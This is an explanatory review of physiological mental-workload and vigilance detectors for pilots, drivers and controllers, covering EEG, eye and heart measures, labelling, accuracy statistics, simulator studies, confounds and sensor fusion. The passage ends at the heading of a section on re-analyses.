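# How reliable are physiological workload detectors outside the laboratory?

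## What the detectors measure and how they are tested

A physiological workload detector estimates a person's mental state from signals of the body. Its sensors are usually electrodes on the scalp or chest, or a camera pointed at the eyes, and its software classifies the recordings with labels such as "overloaded" or "drowsy". Engineers have proposed such detectors for pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and control-room operators, whose lapses can kill people and whose mental state is hard to judge from outside. Operators have to stop working to fill in a questionnaire, or do it afterwards, but their heartbeats and brain waves can be recorded continuously while they work. Some proposals also connect the detector to automation, so that a machine takes over a task, or keeps one it would otherwise hand back, when the operator seems unfit for it.

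### Workload and vigilance

Mental workload is commonly defined as the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. A learner driver at a busy roundabout has no capacity left for conversation, while an experienced driver there may chat throughout. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, listed 68 definitions from the research literature and found none that the field as a whole accepts. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, sort the definitions by whether they locate workload in the task's demands, the person's effort, the resulting performance, or some interaction of these.

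Whether a detector measures demand or effort matters in practice, because the two can differ. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) describes a disengaged operator who puts little effort into a very demanding task. A demand detector should give a high reading for that operator and an effort detector a low one, and both would be correct. People may also have more than one pool of mental capacity. According to psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources, which is why a driver copes better with spoken directions than with written ones. A single workload score does not distinguish visual load from auditory load.

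Nobody can observe workload directly. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, the chapter that introduced the field's most popular questionnaire, calls workload a "hypothetical construct" and defines it as the burden on a person of reaching a certain level of performance. It has no physical unit, no clear zero and no objective standard for checking a measurement, such as the blood sample police can use to check a breathalyser. Researchers can only infer workload from measures that ought to vary with it, and these often disagree, as the next section describes.

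Vigilance is the ability to stay attentive and respond over long periods, typically while very little happens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as the ability to monitor the environment for rare but critical events. The paper distinguishes vigilance from arousal, the body's general readiness to react, which vigilance requires but which is not directed at any particular target. Laboratory research on vigilance goes back to Norman Mackworth, whom the British commissioned in 1943 to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. The decline in detections over the course of such a task is called the "vigilance decrement".

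Researchers can see that an observer missed a signal, but not why. Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement* that an observer who reports fewer targets may have become worse at telling them from non-targets, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or been looking or thinking elsewhere for a while. Drowsiness can make people miss signals, but they can also lose vigilance while wide awake, through boredom or daydreaming, so a monitor that detects sleepiness will not necessarily detect inattention.

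Very low workload can become a vigilance problem. In *Mental Workload Assessment Using Deep Learning Models from EEG Signals*, Kingphai and Moshfeghi describe the usual view of workload and performance as an inverted U. Performance is best at a moderate workload and declines when demands exceed the operator's capacity or when the operator has so little to do that attention drifts.

### Brain, eyes and heart

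Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the recording into frequency bands and computes the strength, or power, of each. Workload research mostly uses theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) and alpha (about 8 to 12). As workload rises, researchers expect theta power to increase over the front of the head and alpha power to fall over the parietal region, towards the back. The standard interpretation, given by Alsanousi and Prabhu, is that theta reflects working memory and mental control, while falling alpha reflects reduced inhibition in regions the task engages.

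*Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, an article on physiological measures of cognitive load, notes that theta power also increases with sleepiness and with fatigue after long mental work. An overloaded controller and a sleepy one could therefore show the same rise in theta, though they need opposite kinds of help. Alpha power may distinguish them, since it tends to increase with fatigue and when the eyes close, but only if the detector uses both bands together and was trained on data from both conditions.

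Researchers who monitor the eyes mainly measure pupil size, which increases with mental effort. Dim light widens the pupil far more than most mental tasks do, so a cloud passing a cockpit window can distort the measurement. Longo and colleagues add that the pupil stops responding once a person is overloaded, which is the condition a safety system needs to detect. People tend to blink less often and more briefly during visually demanding work, and more often again as they tire. Their fixations also lengthen when they have to extract information from one place. These changes may depend more on how much there is to look at than on how hard the person is thinking. Eyelid closure is mainly a measure of drowsiness, since a sleepy person's eyelids stay shut for longer.

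Researchers expect the heart to beat faster and more regularly under mental workload, because the autonomic nervous system shifts from its calming (parasympathetic) branch towards its activating (sympathetic) one. "Heart-rate variability" covers several statistics of the time between beats. A common one, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 20, −30 and 20, and RMSSD is about 24 milliseconds. Other statistics measure slower rhythms and need longer recordings, so two studies of "variability" may not have measured the same thing. Heart rate and all of these statistics also respond to exercise, heat, breathing and emotion. A pilot's pulse during a difficult landing reflects some mixture of thinking, muscular work and fear, and the proportions cannot be determined from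 the pulse alone.

Many studies also measure skin conductance or breathing, which likewise change with general arousal. According to Alsanousi and Prabhu, EEG is closest to the mental processes of interest but is awkward to use outside the laboratory, while heart and skin sensors are easy to wear but much less specific.

### From electrode to estimate

*Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures* (Hogervorst, Brouwer and van Erp, 2014) reports a small experiment that illustrates the whole processing chain. Fourteen people watched letters appear on a screen, one every two and a half seconds, and pressed a key to mark each as a target or not. The task was the n-back, in which a letter is a target if it matches the one shown n steps earlier. The hardest version was the 2-back. In the easiest, the 0-back, the target was always the letter x. Participants worked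 in two-minute blocks of 48 letters.

Seven scalp electrodes sampled the voltage 256 times a second. Blinks, jaw muscles and loose contacts also produce voltages, called artefacts, which are often larger than those from the brain. Hogervorst and colleagues discarded stretches in which the signal varied implausibly, but left blinks in to keep the method simple enough for live use. An earlier analysis had given them no reason to think that eye signals were helping the classification. Many other groups use independent component analysis, which separates the channels into statistically independent sources so that an analyst can delete those that come from eyes or muscles. Alsanousi and Prabhu caution that this may need manual selection, which is hard to do in real time, and that aggressive cleaning can remove part of the workload signal.

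The software then cut the recording into epochs, slices that ran from half a second before each letter to two seconds after it. For each epoch and electrode, it computed the power at 37 frequencies between 2 and 20 cycles per second, then averaged the results over the 48 letters of a block. With seven electrodes, this gave 259 numbers, or features, to represent two minutes of brain activity.

Researchers then fit a classifier, a statistical model, to recordings whose state they know and use it to assign new recordings to a state. Hogervorst and colleagues tried two types. One, a linear support vector machine, looks for the boundary that separates the "high" workload examples from the "low" ones with the widest margin. The other produces a probability of high workload, which a threshold (say 0.5) converts into a decision. The team fitted a separate model for each participant on twelve blocks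 from the earlier part of the experiment and tested it on four blocks from the end. Each model therefore had only twelve training examples with 259 features each, an imbalance that is common in this field. With so many features, some combination will separate the training examples perfectly by chance, so only performance on data not used in the fitting shows how well a classifier works.

A live detector must do all this continuously, usually on overlapping windows of data. *Divergent eye–brain–heart fatigue signatures during sustained simulated agricultural operations* (2026), for instance, uses 30-second windows that advance five seconds at a time. Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, give 30 seconds as typical for EEG, with windows as short as three seconds where speed matters more. Longer windows give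 steadier estimates but take longer to reflect changes. If demands jump suddenly, a 30-second window still holds mostly old data for the next 15 seconds, which is a long delay in an aircraft near the ground.

### Where the "true" answer comes from

Workload has no objective standard, so the labels used to train and test a classifier are proxies. Of 25 experiments and field studies in Alsanousi and Prabhu's review, 21 manipulated task demands, 18 collected ratings of workload or effort, and 16 used performance. Many combined these methods.

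Task difficulty is the simplest label. In *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026), eleven people did each task in an easy and a hard version, and every recording was labelled by version, regardless of how the person reported feeling. Such labels are unambiguous and easy to assign, but they describe the task rather than the person's effort. A skilled participant may find the hard version easy, and a struggling one may give up on it and relax. The hard version also tends to differ in other ways. If it puts more objects on the screen or requires more hand movements, a classifier can separate the conditions without any information about mental effort. Hogervorst and colleagues chose the n-back to avoid this, because the letters and key presses stay the same at every level. However, the n-back is less like real work. *REVELIO* (2025),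 a project on estimating task load across different settings, identifies this as a problem with such labels, since it is unclear which n corresponds to a busy hour in a control room.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload through people's own ratings, from 0 to 100, on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the respondent then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings. *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (2026) uses this questionnaire to label several datasets, including one from people watching video feeds from several robots.

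Hart and Staveland acknowledged that people remember only part of what a task was like, bring preconceptions to the rating, and mean different things by "workload". One person may give a rating of 70 because of time pressure, while another gives the same rating because of the effort spent. Ratings are also collected too rarely. *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection* (2026), which concerns air traffic controllers in remote towers, discusses the common practice of copying one rating onto every short window of a scenario. If a controller rates ten minutes of work once and the software divides them into two-second epochs, all 300 epochs get the same label, including those in which nothing was happening.

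Performance can be measured more often, and it is the natural choice for vigilance. Researchers count missed targets or time how quickly someone presses a button when a light comes on at random intervals. Performance is less satisfactory as a measure of workload because, as *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (2026) notes, operators may keep up their performance while workload climbs and their reserve shrinks. Labels based on errors would class these operators as fine until they fail, but a detector is useful mainly for the warning it gives before then. Some groups try to build a better label by combining several kinds of data. *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (2026) uses a continuous score from a pilot-training simulator, based on flight logs, task difficulty, skill and learning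 rate. The reasoning is that once difficulty and skill are fixed, performance depends largely on mental effort. This is plausible if the trainee is motivated, but doubtful if the trainee is bored or unlucky.

A detector's accuracy is how often its output matches a label. A detector with 85% accuracy could be tracking workload better than the label does, or both could be tracking the same irrelevant feature of the task.

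### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector labels 1,000 epochs, and in 100 of them the operator really was overloaded.

| True state | Detector output "overload" | Detector output "normal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all epochs that the detector labels correctly, here 890 (80 plus 810) out of 1,000, or 89%. Sensitivity is the share of true overload epochs that it detects, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of normal epochs that it leaves unflagged, 810 out of 900, or 90%.

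An accuracy figure means little without its chance level, the score that guessing would reach. The detector in the example is 89% accurate, but a device that always outputs "normal" would score 90% and never detect anything. The chance level is 50% with two equally common states and 33% with three. When some states are more common than others, the fair comparison is with always guessing the most common one. Another measure, "balanced accuracy", averages sensitivity and specificity. It is 85% for the detector in the example and 50% for the device that always outputs "normal".

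Small tests are also hard to interpret because guessing sometimes scores well. Hogervorst and colleagues had four test blocks from each of 14 people, 56 decisions in all, and calculated that average accuracy had to reach 61% for the probability of guessing that well to be 5% or less. Four blocks are too few to rule out luck for a single participant, because guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen.

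Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where the designer sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more overload but causes more false alarms. Studies often summarise performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen overload epoch scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In practice, though, a detector is used at one threshold, and the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, often matters most to the user. It depends heavily on how rare overload is, and is worked out in the section on gating decisions.

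### A ladder of tests

Two detectors with the same accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness if one group tested on data from the same afternoon as the training data and the other tested on new people a month later. Kingphai and Moshfeghi classify EEG studies by what separates the training data from the test data, and their categories can be roughly ordered by how demanding the test is.

The least demanding test uses training and test data from the same person, task and session. Many studies shuffle the epochs before splitting them, which puts nearly identical neighbouring epochs in both the training and test sets. This is a form of data leakage, discussed in the section on re-analyses. Training on the earlier part of the data and testing on the later part is more realistic, because a real detector can't train on future data. Hogervorst and colleagues did this, but their "sessions" were parts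 of a single laboratory visit, separated by breaks, so their result doesn't show how well the detector would work the next day.

A cross-session test uses a later recording of the same person. Between sessions, researchers remove the electrodes and put them back in slightly different places, and the person's sleep, coffee intake and familiarity with the task change. In a cross-subject test, the classifier has no data from the person it is tested on. Researchers typically leave out one participant, train on the rest, and repeat until everyone has been left out once. Skulls, resting heart rates and strategies all differ between people. Developers can reduce both problems by calibrating the detector with labelled data from the new user or the new day, but this takes up the user's time, and a pilot may refuse to do twenty minutes of memory tasks before every flight.

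Cross-task tests train a detector on one activity, such as the n-back, and test it on another, such as simulated flying. They come closest to showing whether the detector measures workload in general or only responses specific to one task. They also matter because employers cannot easily collect labelled examples of overload on the job. An airline, for example, would not deliberately overload a crew with passengers aboard.

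The highest level of testing is during real work, where people talk, turn their heads, sweat and worry, daylight changes, and shifts last eight hours. Trustworthy workload labels are scarcest at this level, so field studies can often show only that a signal differs between phases of the work, such as take-off and cruise. This is a weaker finding than detecting overload correctly. The levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty. For example, a cross-subject test in a quiet room may be easier to pass than a cross-session test in a moving vehicle.

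### What the output is for

The standard a detector must meet depends on its use. The least demanding use is evaluating a design, such as comparing two cockpit displays. Analysts can clean the data afterwards, calibrate for each participant and average over many people and minutes. If each epoch had an independent 70% chance of being labelled correctly, the majority label across 100 epochs would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a badly placed electrode spoils a whole recording, but random errors largely cancel out. A sensor that is too inaccurate to judge one pilot's workload at one moment may therefore still show which display is harder to use.

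Advice is harder to get right because it concerns one person at one moment, as with a drowsiness warning in a car or a message telling a supervisor that a controller seems overloaded. The recipient can still disregard the advice, which limits the damage from a single false alarm, but after repeated false alarms people stop paying attention to the warnings.

The most demanding use of a detector is as a gate, a rule that permits, blocks or triggers an automated action according to the detector's output. Gates are a form of adaptive automation, which changes how much it does according to the situation or the operator's state. They usually work in a closed loop, in which the output changes the task while the person is doing it, and this changes the person's state and then the output again. A gate acts on one person at a time, so its errors cannot be averaged out over a group. The effect of an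 error depends on what the gate controls. Where overload triggers an automatic takeover, a false alarm removes control from a pilot who was managing well, and a miss leaves an overloaded pilot without help. Where drowsiness blocks the handover of a self-driving car to its driver, a miss gives a drowsy person control at speed, and a false alarm leaves the automation driving in conditions it may not be able to handle.

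## Controlled experiments: which signals change with workload

In a controlled experiment, researchers make a task harder or easier, keep everything else as constant as they can, and see which signals change. Signals that stay the same are of little use for detecting workload, but even those that change may not be useful, because these experiments mostly compare averages over many people and several minutes, while a detector has to estimate one person's workload at one moment.

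### Fourteen pilots in an A320 simulator

Many workload experiments combine two or three kinds of measurement, but Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026) used eight at once in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*. They recruited 16 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 family and excluded two who reported being sleepy beforehand. The other 14, all men, had 950 to 17,500 flying hours. Each sat alone in the first officer's seat of a high-fidelity simulator for about an hour of cruise flight in good weather, with the autopilot handling most of the work.

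The pilots heard a new heading roughly every 22 seconds and set a dial according to an n-back rule. In the 0-back they entered the heading they had just heard, and in the 3-back they entered the one from three commands earlier. They also watched the altitude and corrected it whenever it drifted more than 40 feet from 20,000 feet. They completed eight five-minute blocks, two at each of four difficulty levels, in mixed order. Every block had 13 heading commands, so the harder levels required more memory but hardly any more movement.

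The n-back task changed the pilots' workload as intended. Their average ratings rose from "very low" in the 0-back to "high" in the 3-back, and their accuracy on the headings was 27 percentage points lower in the 3-back.

The eight methods were EEG, heart recordings, blood pressure, breathing, skin conductance, skin temperature, eye tracking and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). fNIRS shines infrared light through the scalp to estimate how much of the haemoglobin in the outer brain is carrying oxygen. Active brain tissue receives more fresh blood than it needs, so oxygenated haemoglobin should rise there and deoxygenated haemoglobin should fall.

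Four difficulty levels make six pairs. The table lists the pairs between which each measure differed significantly.

| Measure | Pairs separated | Which pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' own ratings | 6 of 6 | All |
| Deoxygenated haemoglobin, left side | 5 | All except 0-back and 1-back |
| Heart rate | 4 | All except 0-back and 1-back, 2-back and 3-back |
| Theta power at Fz (front, midline) | 3 | 0 and 2, 0 and 3, 1 and 3 |
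| Deoxygenated haemoglobin, right side | 3 | 3-back from each other level |
| Oxygenated haemoglobin, each side | 3 | Different pairs on each side, in no steady direction |
| Theta power at F3 (front left) | 1 | 0 and 3 |
| Breathing rate | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Skin conductance | 1 | 0 and 3 |
| Theta at F4, parietal alpha, five gaze measures, blood pressure, skin temperature, RMSSD and three similar statistics | 0 | None |

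Theta power at Fz was about 20% higher in the 3-back than in the 0-back, but it did not separate any two neighbouring levels. Heart rate was 8 beats per minute higher in the 3-back and did not change between the two easiest levels. The paper counts the average interval between beats as a measure of variability, but it is only heart rate in another form and separated the same four pairs of levels. None of the statistics that describe how much the intervals vary separated any pair. In their discussion, Hamann and colleagues rank oxygenated haemoglobin on the left side as the best fNIRS measure. This conflicts with their result tables, where oxygenated haemoglobin rose and fell from level to level while deoxygenated haemoglobin changed steadily.

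Parietal alpha, one of the two EEG signals that workload researchers rely on most, did not change with workload. Hamann and colleagues suspect that frequent switching between the heading and altitude tasks hid the effect, which would be a serious problem in a cockpit, where pilots switch tasks all the time. The five gaze measures were the share of time spent looking at each of three displays and two counts of how often the eyes moved between areas. The gaze result is easier to explain because the instructions largely dictated where to look, and did so identically at every level. The paper reports neither pupil size nor blinks, and two pilots' eye recordings were unusable, so the study does not show what eye tracking could do in a richer task.

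The weaker results in the table may be due to chance. The team tested 26 physiological measures, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would come out significant even if none responded to workload. Hamann and colleagues also conclude that their pilots experienced only medium workload, so the experiment did not test overload. Hogervorst and colleagues left the 3-back out of their letter task because many people find it too difficult and give up. Experiments like these therefore compare easy work with fairly hard work, but a safety system mainly has to detect when a person can no longer cope.

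### Why a group average does not give a reading

Heart rate rose by an average of 8.15 beats per minute, with a standard error of 2.40. The rise was statistically significant, meaning that an average difference this large would be unlikely if the 3-back had no effect, but heart rate may not have risen in every pilot. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 14, the number of pilots, gives a standard deviation of about 9 beats per minute for the individual changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 18% of pilots, or two or three of the 14, would have had no rise or a fall.

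Detecting workload from a single reading is harder than comparing two averages from the same pilot at known workload levels. Suppose, for illustration, that heart rate averages 70 beats per minute under low workload and 78 under high workload, and that single readings scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 10. The best threshold is 74, halfway between the averages and 0.4 standard deviations from each. About 34% of readings fall on the wrong side, so the detector is right 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Testing a thousand pilots instead of 14 would make the difference between the averages far more certain, but the two sets of readings would overlap just as much.

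If a signal's readings in two equally common states follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart, the best threshold gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2). Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Separation d | Accuracy for one reading |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 84% |
| 3.3 | 95% |

Most published effects are near the top of this table. In the multitasking experiment of *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates*, theta power rose with workload (p < 0.001), but the separation was only 0.20. *Linking the multiple-demand cognitive control system to human electrophysiological activity* summarises a meta-analysis by Chikhi and colleagues of 24 EEG studies with 723 participants. Greater mental demand raised theta power by 0.68 standard deviations and beta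 power (about 15 to 30 cycles per second) by 0.50, and lowered alpha power by 0.25. Taken one at a time, these effects correspond to accuracies of about 63%, 60% and 55%. The conversion is rough because researchers standardise effects differently when they test the same people twice. A classifier can do much better by using many electrodes, longer recordings and a model fitted to one person. Hogervorst and colleagues reached 86% this way with two minutes of EEG.

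In an earlier group analysis of essentially the same recordings, heart rate was among the measures most strongly associated with workload. But when the team trained classifiers on each person's heart signals, accuracy reached only 61%, barely above chance. Heart rate had fallen steadily over the session as people settled in. The easy and hard blocks were spread evenly through the hour, so this drift cancelled out in the group averages, but it fully affected classifiers trained on the early blocks and tested on the last ones.

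Group averages can also hide individual responses. If one person's heart speeds up under load and another's slows down, the average may not change, although a detector fitted to each of them could work. A null result such as the one for parietal alpha therefore does not prove that the signal is useless for every pilot.

### What the reviews add

*A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) covers 91 studies of 78 measures. Of 403 reported tests, 292 (72%) showed a statistically significant relation with workload. The share was 76% for heart and circulation measures, 73% for EEG and 67% for eye movements. By setting, it ranged from 87% in driving studies to 67% in aviation. Heart rate, the most common single measure, was significant in 25 of 36 tests overall but in only 12 of 21 in aviation.

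Tao and colleagues call a measure "valid" when it changes significantly with workload, so the 72% is the share of experiments that found such a change, not how accurately the measures detect workload. It also doesn't show how large the changes were. The median study had 16 participants, and a study of that size that tests everyone under two conditions will miss a true effect of half a standard deviation slightly more than half the time. Many of the null results may therefore be false. The significant effects are probably too large on average, because only large differences reach significance in small samples and researchers are less likely to publish null results.

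The significant results also don't always agree on the direction of change. According to Tao and colleagues, most studies found that as workload rises, SDNN, the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats, falls and RMSSD rises. But the two measures normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.89 in *Effects of Noise Exposure and Mental Workload on Physiological Responses*, so it is hard to see how both findings could hold in general.

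In *Detecting and Predicting Pilot Mental Workload Using Heart Rate Variability*, Wang, Houghton and Majumdar (2024) reviewed 29 papers on pilots, nine of which included recordings made in flight. They also found that heart rate changed more consistently with workload than its variability did. Heart rate rose with workload in 13 of the 15 studies that compared it. SDNN, a measure of variability, fell in three studies, rose in one and did not change significantly in three. The ratio of slow to fast rhythms in the heartbeat, which many researchers treat as an index of stress on the nervous system, rose in three, fell in one and did not change significantly in two. Wang and colleagues explain that mental demand tends to weaken both rhythms, so the ratio rises or falls depending on which weakens more. About a third of the studies had ten participants or fewer. Eight groups had built workload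 classifiers from heart data. The best exceeded 90% accuracy for two levels of workload, but one that had to distinguish three levels stayed below 50%, against a chance level of 33%.

Part of the inconsistency comes from the tasks. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 experiments that used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a NASA computer task that imitates a pilot's simultaneous duties. Only seven papers described the settings well enough for others to repeat the experiment. "Low" workload meant anything from 0.6 to 17.2 events a minute and "high" from 9 to 65, so one laboratory's low condition had almost twice as many events a minute as another's high condition. Neither Pontiggia and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues thought the studies were similar enough to pool in a meta-analysis.

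Pupils can narrow when a task becomes very hard. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes a study of the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at intermediate difficulty and narrower when the game was very easy or very hard. In a listening task in virtual reality, pupils shrank at the hardest level while participants' frustration rose sharply. A medium-sized pupil could therefore mean that someone is working comfortably or that they are overwhelmed and giving up, and a detector with a single threshold would not distinguish between the two.

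### Measures that work separately but disagree

If heart rate, theta power and pupil size all reflect one underlying quantity, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Few experiments have enough participants to check this, but *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) reports one that does. Its 150 participants operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle while looking for threats, for changes on a display, or for both. The team recorded EEG, heart activity, eye movements, blood oxygenation in the frontal brain and the speed of blood flow to the brain, and collected workload ratings.

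Several measures responded to the task, but to different aspects of it. Eye fixation duration and one EEG index distinguished doing one task from doing two. Other measures distinguished the two single tasks from each other but were worse at showing when a person was doing both. Each measure gave consistent results for the same person. Matthews and colleagues looked for a general workload factor, a single quantity that would explain why the measures rise and fall together across people, but did not find one. A related conference paper, *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014), reported several factors, each tied to a single bodily system. Both papers advise caution in assessing an individual operator.

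The choice of sensor partly determines who counts as overloaded. If heart and brain measures hardly correlate, a heart-based detector and an EEG-based detector will flag different people, even if both measures change significantly with workload in the laboratory.

Physiological measures agree little better with people's own ratings of workload. *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding* puts the usual correlation between NASA-TLX ratings and heart-rate variability at 0.10 to 0.30, so each accounts for 1% to 9% of the variation in the other. The crowding study found correlations of 0.64 to 0.79, but attributes these largely to pooling three sharply different conditions. Crowding changed both measures, so they correlate across conditions even if they are barely related within each one. In simulations of military medical evacuation, *Heart Rate Variability and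 Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* found near-zero correlations between the ratings and unadjusted heart measures. In *HRV-Based Multimodal Physiological Signal Monitoring Using Wearable Biosensors in Human–Computer Interaction*, players of a strategy game reported much higher workload when multitasking, but their heart-rate variability did not differ significantly.

Some of this disagreement matters less for a detector fitted to one user, which depends on whether the signals move together within that person. One person's resting heart rate may be 55 beats per minute and another's 80, so comparing raw values across people reveals little about who is working harder, even if both hearts respond perfectly to workload. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) accept that the evidence for agreement may be stronger within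 individuals. They still doubt that workload is a single thing, because the same kind of measure has moved in opposite directions in different experiments. For example, heart-rate variability usually falls under load, but it rose in some of the simulations they cite.

They also describe a way to avoid the problem by testing only whether a signal predicts something important, such as errors, rather than whether it measures workload. This suits a safety system, whose purpose is to prevent failures. But researchers also have to demonstrate the link to performance for each task. In the ten attention-demanding tasks that Matthews and his co-authors tabulate, people who reported higher workload performed significantly worse in only four, and the strongest correlation was −0.35.

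### Light, movement, speech, stress and fatigue

A signal that changes with workload can also change for other reasons. In the laboratory, experimenters hold those other influences constant, so they can easily overlook them when they see the signal respond to workload. Hogervorst and colleagues classified workload from pupil size with 75% accuracy, but they used a screen of constant brightness in a room with fixed lighting, and no cockpit or car has those conditions.

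Physical effort can cause both false alarms and missed detections. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* cites a study in which squatting raised participants' heart rates, which a detector could have mistaken for mental load. The review also warns that heavy physical work can hide a mental effect. Physical and mental effects on heart rate also differ greatly in size. One scale for industrial workers, described in *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, covers physical and mental work together and puts "moderate" workload at 100 to 125 beats per minute and "high" at 125 to 150. The 8-beat difference between the easiest and hardest levels in the A320 simulator would mostly fall within one of these bands.

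Speech can make a detector look better than it is. Air traffic controllers talk more when they are busy, and talking changes their breathing, so a classifier that uses breathing could score well without responding to mental effort. Hogervorst and colleagues point out that if workload is detected through talking, a microphone would measure the talking more directly than a chest strap.

Bagheri (2022), in *Toward a Passive Brain Computer Interface for Simultaneous Detection of Mental Workload*, tested the effect of stress. Eighteen people solved easy and difficult arithmetic problems, without time pressure, in alternating relaxed and stressed blocks. They watched a calming video before the relaxed blocks and were falsely led to expect, before the stressed blocks, that they would give a ten-minute talk to a panel that included a body-language expert. Heart rate was higher in stressed blocks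 (84.6 beats per minute on average) than in relaxed ones (82.2), but did not differ between easy and difficult problems.

Bagheri then trained EEG classifiers to separate easy from difficult problems. They were 72.6% accurate when the training and test data came from the same emotional state, but only 56.3% when one came from relaxed blocks and the other from stressed blocks. Training on both states raised accuracy to 66.9%. Stress was easier to detect than workload from the same EEG recordings, with an accuracy of about 85%.

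The size of this drop is uncertain. An earlier, similar test by Mühl and colleagues on 24 people found a smaller drop, from about 72% to 69%, by Bagheri's account. Their participants gave their talk before the task and may have calmed down, whereas Bagheri's were still dreading theirs. Bagheri's test may also exaggerate the drop. The same-state classifiers were trained and tested on overlapping four-second slices of the same blocks, so they may have benefited from near-duplicates that the cross-state classifiers did not have. Even a small drop would matter in an emergency, because developers are unlikely to have training data from frightened pilots.

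Fatigue changes the signals even when the task stays the same. In *Cognitive tasks elicit mental fatigue and impair subsequent physical task endurance*, people who did a 2-back or a similarly demanding task had faster and more regular heartbeats than a control group. Over the four blocks, however, heart rate slowed and variability rose in all the groups. A detector with a fixed threshold would have indicated a falling workload although the task had not become any easier. *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, a meta-analysis, found that fatigue slightly strengthens the slow rhythms in the heartbeat, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, with no clear effect on the fast ones. Sleepiness raises theta power, which can make a detector overestimate workload instead, and *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* notes that any surprising event also raises it briefly. The A320 pilots became significantly sleepier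 within just one hour. Hamann and colleagues mixed the order of the blocks, which keeps sleepiness from distorting the averages, but a detector used at work has to handle tasks in whatever order they occur.

### Does combining sensors help?

The usual reply is that no single signal has to be sufficient, because sensors that make different mistakes should correct one another. Tao et al. and Hamann et al. both recommend combining them. The A320 experiment does not test this, because the team analysed each measure separately.

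Hogervorst and colleagues tested whether adding other sensors to EEG improves workload detection. EEG alone was 86% accurate in telling two-minute blocks of high workload from low. Adding eye measures raised accuracy to 91%, adding heart, skin and breathing measures raised it to 89%, and combining all the measures was no better than EEG plus eye measures. None of these gains was statistically significant. In case the many EEG features were outweighing the few from other sensors, the team also built a separate model for each feature and averaged the resulting probabilities, but this did no better. The gains were no larger when they made the problem harder by using 30-second segments, so EEG was not simply too accurate to improve on. Their survey of earlier work found no study with a large and statistically reliable benefit from adding sensors. In one simulation of remote piloting, for instance,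 using EEG alone lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

The 91% accuracy that Hogervorst and colleagues observed when they combined EEG with eye measures is about what sensors with independent errors would produce. By the formula given earlier, accuracies of 86% for EEG and 75% for the eye measures correspond to separations of 2.16 and 1.35 standard deviations. If their errors were independent, the combined separation would be √(2.16² + 1.35²) = 2.55, which gives an accuracy of 90%. Hogervorst and colleagues suggest that the signals are too closely related to add much to one another, but the experiment cannot show this, especially since only a gain of around ten points could have reached significance with 14 participants. The experiment does suggest that a weaker sensor adds only a few points to a good one, even in favourable conditions.

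Combining several statistics from the same sensor helps even less. Hogervorst and colleagues found no significant improvement from using all of a sensor's features instead of its best one, which is unsurprising because measures such as SDNN and RMSSD are strongly correlated.

Sensors' errors are also least likely to be independent in the situations where independence matters most. Fear speeds up the heart, makes the palms sweat and alters the EEG at the same time, so three sensors may agree and all be wrong about workload. An additional sensor is more useful here if it measures the disturbance itself. A motion sensor can show that a controller's pulse rose because she stood up, and a light meter can show that a pilot's pupils widened because the aircraft flew into cloud. The classifier must then be trained on examples of high and low workload under each of those conditions, and Bagheri's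 results show that this may recover only part of the lost accuracy.

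## Re-analyses of recorded data: inflated accuracy and failed reproducibility

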